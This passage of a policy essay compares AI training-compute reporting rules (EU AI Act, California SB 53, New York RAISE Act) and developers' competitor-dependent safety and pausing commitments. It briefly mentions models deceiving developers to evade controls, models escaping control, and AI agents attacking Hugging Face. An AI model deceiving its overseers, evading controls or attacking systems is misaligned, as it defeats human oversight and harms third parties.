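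In practice, developers should usually notify the European Commission before training starts if they expect to pass the computing limit. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that developers have to allocate computing resources in advance, so they should estimate the total before the main run. If the estimate is below the limit, they must keep monitoring their use because plans can change.

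In its guidelines, the European Commission asks for notice when a developer can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", which is a looser test than the AI Act's "known". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A developer accused of notifying late could argue that its plans were still uncertain.

The programme with 100,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations in about three days. If it made its estimate on the day the run began and then took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, it would by then have reached nearly five times the threshold. The Commission could object that it had not given notice "without delay".

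Plans to add safeguards count for much less than plans to train a model. A developer may argue that its model is not among the most capable, and may use forecast test results as evidence. But the Commission will not exempt a model because of safeguards that the developer has installed or plans to install, and the developer's duties continue while officials consider its argument. This difference is sensible because a company can easily promise future safeguards and might escape regulation by doing so, whereas it gains nothing from the regulator by exaggerating how much computing it will use.

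If a developer fails to notify the European Commission, the Commission can itself classify the model and impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026.

### Training begun, computing intended

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies a little later, once training has begun. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations of computing power. A company that has only announced a training run and bought the chips for it falls outside the definition.

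SB 53 applies from the start of training if the company "intends to use" 10^26 operations. Without those words, the company running the programme with 100,000 chips would be outside the law for the 29 days it would take to reach that figure. SB 53 does not say how to prove what a company intended, but the company's budget, chip reservations and internal messages would probably show it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a frontier developer in the same words (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Both states reserve their heavier duties for "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An independent start-up that had raised billions for its first model but had no revenue would be exempt from those duties, however ambitious its plans.

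New York also requires a filing. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. An established company will therefore have to identify itself before it develops its next model there. But it renews the statement only every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported facts change materially, so officials may not hear about each new training run. The duty also can't apply before a company's first run, because a company becomes a frontier developer only when it starts training.

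Both definitions are also unclear about companies that adapt somebody else's model. The calculation includes later training that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", but according to Lawfare, it is unclear whether the original developer's computing counts too. If it does, the definitions might wrongly include Airbnb as a frontier developer for adjusting Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. Otherwise, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could adapt published models and offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight. Lawfare suggests counting all the computing but limiting the definition to companies with a substantial AI development business. The California Department of Technology has a role in recommending changes to these definitions, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

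### Duties that wait for a release or an incident

Starting a training run makes a company a frontier developer, but some of its most important duties come later. In both states, the company must publish a transparency report on a model before or when it deploys the model, meaning makes it available to others. This duty doesn't apply to a model used only inside the company. That is a serious gap if the danger is fully automated AI research, because a company could use its best model to build the next one without releasing either.

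The laws partly fill this gap. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use as well as release. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could give officials early warning, although they depend on the developer's own judgement of the risk.

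California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states require developers to warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer must report that a model deceived it to get around its controls if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a frontier model without the developer having to report it under this definition. The California State Assembly's list of changes to the bill includes limiting some incident categories to cases of actual harm.

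SB 53 also penalises frontier developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty makes developers' reassurances only slightly more credible. Lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual sales for a company with revenue of $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives $1 million as New York's cap for each violation.

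| Rule | What officials look for | Threshold (operations) | Deadline | Who judges | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 2024 (never final) | A training run or cluster, under way or planned within six months | 10^26 for a run; 10^20 a second for a cluster | Quarterly notice; answers in 30 days | Commerce Department | Set by the Defense Production Act |
| EU AI Act | A developer's estimate or actual use of training compute | 10^25 | Two weeks | European Commission, then EU courts | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
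| California SB 53 | Training begun, with enough computing used or intended | 10^26 | By release for reports; 15 days for incidents | Attorney General, through the courts | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | 10^26 | By release for reports; 72 hours for incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million per violation |

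By December 2026, no regulator was publicly known to have penalised a company under any of these rules. This is weak evidence of how well the rules work, because the American rule never took effect, New York's law was not yet in force and the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months. Nobody yet knows how a court would treat a developer that planned a run above the threshold but claimed to have planned a smaller one.

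### What rival states could copy

Commerce Department officials could have checked a company's answers by inspecting its premises and questioning its staff under oath, but no country has that authority over another. The proposed rule applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and to people in the United States, so the US government would have learned nothing from it about a Chinese company's training run in Shanghai.

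Domestic law can reach some foreign projects indirectly. Biden's order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers. The EU's rules apply to developers anywhere in the world who put a model on the European market. Both depend on the foreign developer needing something the government controls, so neither reaches a state laboratory that has its own chips and no customers.

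These laws also do little about governments' own projects. New York's definition of a "person" includes only individuals and nongovernmental bodies, and California excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Neither law would do much to reassure a foreign government worried about an American military programme. Companies can also report more freely because officials must keep much of what they say confidential, whereas in an agreement between rival states, each state's reports would go to its competitor.

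States could still borrow some of the wording. A written list of every training run above a stated size planned for the next six months, or a written confirmation that there are none, is much less open to interpretation than a speech about winning a race. Draft AI treaties contain similar declaration duties, but they need inspectors to check the declarations, whereas domestic regulators can use subpoenas.

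Each government could also collect notices from its own companies and pass some of them to the other, much as Triolo suggested for incidents. The United States would struggle to do this now because it has no general federal rule requiring developers to report their training plans, and California and New York mostly collect risk assessments and incident reports.

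## When do AI developers respond to what rivals say or do?

AI developers seldom see the reports that their competitors send to governments, so they learn about each other mostly from speeches, product releases and gossip. Some have published voluntary rules for how they would react to a rival, and each developer usually decides when its own rules apply.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

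OpenAI would have to forecast a rival's progress to apply this promise. A rival's announcement that it was two years from AGI would be weak evidence, because the rival could say so whether or not it was true. Its unreleased models and research would be better evidence, but it has good reason to hide them from a competitor. OpenAI would also have to conclude that the rival was both ahead and careful, and a company that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can easily deny that they are careful.

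The example also considers one project at a time. Suppose three careful rivals each had a 30 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. If their chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 66 per cent of the time, but no single rival would meet the condition. OpenAI could therefore keep racing against several competitors, which is the situation it feared.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the Charter's promise to step aside as a safeguard on the company's own incentives, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns. Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise. The Charter was still on the company's website that June, so it is unclear whether OpenAI considers itself bound by it. Sam Altman had written in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality and that the solution is for nobody to have the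 ring. That is a fair objection to the promise, because a company that joins the leading project helps to concentrate power in it.

### Adjusting to a careless rival

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the April 2025 version, the company would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

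OpenAI's trigger is a rival's release, which is demonstrated conduct. Merely announcing a dangerous product would not meet the condition, and OpenAI could test a released model instead of guessing about it. But OpenAI judges the evidence itself, and the likely result is weaker safeguards.

The reasoning behind the clause is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI stops few people by refusing the same request. This holds only if the two models are about equally capable, since a criminal would benefit from a better one. The reasoning also fails for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a rival's dangerous system doesn't make OpenAI's safer.

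Google DeepMind took a related position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition concerns what rivals do about safety, and again the company can do less if others do little.

### Anthropic's commitments to delay

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now says it cannot commit unilaterally to everything it recommends for the industry.

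Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) includes commitments for three situations, two of which apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress at least doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling here means two years' normal progress in one year, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain, the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

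If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If competitors are close, Anthropic will delay only when it has strong evidence that *every* competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments itself. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection. Under the remaining commitment, which applies to any model, if a competitor introduces a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but need not delay anything.

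| Rule | What sets it off | Who judges | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful rival's estimated closeness to AGI | OpenAI | Tightens, since OpenAI stops racing |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | May loosen |
| Anthropic in the lead | An estimate that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | Tightens until the lead ends |
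| Anthropic among careful rivals | Strong evidence of rivals' safety | Anthropic | Tightens |
| Anthropic and a better safety measure | A rival's adoption of the measure | Anthropic | Tightens, without a required delay |

Anthropic would seldom have such a lead if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is right about the industry. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind. A competitor a few months behind may well count as one that will "soon" catch up.

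A rival's statement could also release Anthropic from a delay. Suppose Anthropic is holding back a model because it believes nobody else is close, and a competitor announces that it will automate its research within weeks. The announcement may be a bluff, but Anthropic would no longer have *clear* evidence of a lead. The same announcement might make a government more cautious, but it would remove one of Anthropic's reasons for caution.

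Doubt has a similar effect when several companies are close. Suppose four rivals are all careful, and Anthropic has an 80 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it has a 41 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about all four. The commitment does not apply if even one rival is secretive or careless.

Anthropic (2026) made explicit in an April revision that it can still pause when it doesn't have to, and its July text says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide, but if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report. The board and the trust might resist a weak excuse, though they too would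 have to rely largely on the company's estimates of its competitors.

### The cost of stopping alone

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that one company can't control the total risk. It says that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

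Whether that is right depends on how a pause affects the other developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's work carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 4 per cent, for a total of about 5 per cent. If the careful developer pauses, only the rival's risk remains. If customers and researchers then move to the rival and raise its risk to 6 per cent, the pause has made things worse. If the rival's risk rises only to 4.5 per cent, the pause has helped. Pausing alone is a mistake only if it adds more risk elsewhere than it removes, and nobody has measured this. A company that would lose revenue by pausing has a reason to overestimate the added risk.

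The main objection to clauses of this kind is that they spread lower standards from firm to firm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out OpenAI's clause. That clause limits the damage by requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the careless rival. If most developers protect their models at 90 on some scale and one releases a model protected at 40, the others could drop to 41 under the same rule, but no lower unless a developer fell below 40.

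The check on overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because each firm assesses its own adjustment. Suppose five firms each relaxed their safeguards, and each adjustment added a 2 per cent chance of severe harm. Each firm might consider its own addition too small to matter, but the chance that at least one adjustment led to severe harm would be nearly 10 per cent.

Anthropic has also had to explain whether it broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who worked on the change at Anthropic and supports it, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if others made no similar commitments. The post accepts that many readers thought Anthropic had firmly promised to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Commenters on the post disputed how explicit the early promises had been. One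 quoted an earlier description of such policies as commitments to delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when competitors kept going. That commenter's reading seems natural to me. A rival or regulator who had relied on the old wording would have been wrong about what Anthropic would do, which is a reason to give the new wording less weight too.

Amodei defends Anthropic's staying near the front by arguing that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that a company can still do this from behind, though less powerfully. If so, a careful company gives up less by falling back than Anthropic's argument suggests. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's lead also draws other companies into a faster race to superintelligence,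 and thinks Anthropic's safety standards are too low to justify this.

### Pausing together

A joint pause would avoid the problem of stopping alone. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, in which a failed safety test triggers a pause. Suppose one developer's test shows that its new model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer would stop work on the model and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. The developers would investigate and reduce the danger, then resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

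This trigger is a demonstrated capability, so the companies don't have to interpret each other's plans. It also tightens safety for everyone at once, which makes it harder for one firm to profit from another's caution. But testers would know that a failed test could halt the whole industry, and they might come under pressure to test less rigorously. Companies would also have to agree on which models were similar. A company that was far behind would lose less from a long pause than the leader would.

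An agreement between rival developers to pause would have the most force, but it is also the hardest option to reconcile with American competition law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between businesses in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they ordinarily treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without hearing any justification. An agreement to stop developing and releasing AI models looks very much like a deal to limit output.

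Felstead compares several designs for a pause. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement, but there is little assurance that anyone will pause. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, though one company's failure would still stop another's work. Notification duties, verification and penalties would make any pause more reliable, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had an agreement.

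A safety defence might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks, but a company could spend years finding out, while at risk of triple damages. Felstead thinks new guidance from competition authorities would help. The cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In June 2026, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to do so.

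### The promises of 2026

By then Anthropic had said, in an essay that Felstead discusses, that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This offer would not require Anthropic to do anything until somebody could verify a rival's pause, and nobody had a system for that. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter had asked for a six-month halt and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory had paused.

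In September, an accident at a rival contributed to a firmer promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and agents built on OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. This response increased caution, though no competitor clause required it. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals would instead permit less caution.

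Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

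UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI promised a similar arrangement for evaluators. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation. Because the accord is voluntary, signing it shows what a company was willing to endorse in public, but is much weaker evidence of what the company will let an evaluator see.

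#### What evaluators can see

Anthropic began to carry out its promise within about a month. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

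The limit on architecture could matter for pacing because better designs are one source of progress. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was reviewing one part of an Anthropic risk report and needed permission to publish.

Reuters had reported that same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Experts also worried that the reviewers might not be independent, since the companies choose them. Even so, evaluators inside a company could check whether a promised delay has happened, which a rival can't do.

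#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic gave them such a delay to check on 30 November. It had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports that it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

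Another new rule limits the use of AI to build its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

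A fixed wait like this has the advantage of slowing a fast development cycle more than a slow one. Suppose each model takes 90 days to help produce the next. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days and make progress about 13 per cent slower, while a 90-day wait would halve the pace. If automation cut the cycle to 14 days, a 14-day wait would also halve the pace. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

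| Pledge | Evidence of action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | METR staff at work since October, on published terms |
| OpenAI: similar access for evaluators | A promise, and reports of talks over what reviewers could publish |
| Six companies: the White House accord | Signatures in September |
| Anthropic: later training, paused releases and a 14-day wait | The company's own account |
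| Coordinated limits on progress | Proposals |

A six-week delay is a credible signal if Anthropic was otherwise ready to train, because it would be giving up some of its lead. If it led by three months, it would lose half of that. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was ready, and a company that needed the time anyway could make the same announcement. It was also too soon to judge the delay in early December, since Amodei had said Anthropic would extend it if the safeguards weren't good enough by January.

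Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models in the weeks before it announced the delay. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI released two new models that month. Since these releases came first, they don't show that Google or OpenAI refused to follow Anthropic, but they do mean that Anthropic acted without the matching restraint it had asked for in June. It did so even though its new policy didn't require the delay, and despite the old argument against stopping alone.

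OpenAI had made its own proposal in late November. It published figures showing how its models' perplexity had improved over time, invited other companies to do the same, and suggested using perplexity as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Companies could compare these figures instead of relying on each other's public statements, but perplexity misses much of what a model gains from later training, and the figures are comparable only if everyone tests on the same text. Before using perplexity to trigger a joint slowdown, companies would need an outside auditor to run the test on their unreleased models, and probably a change in the law to let them agree on how to respond.
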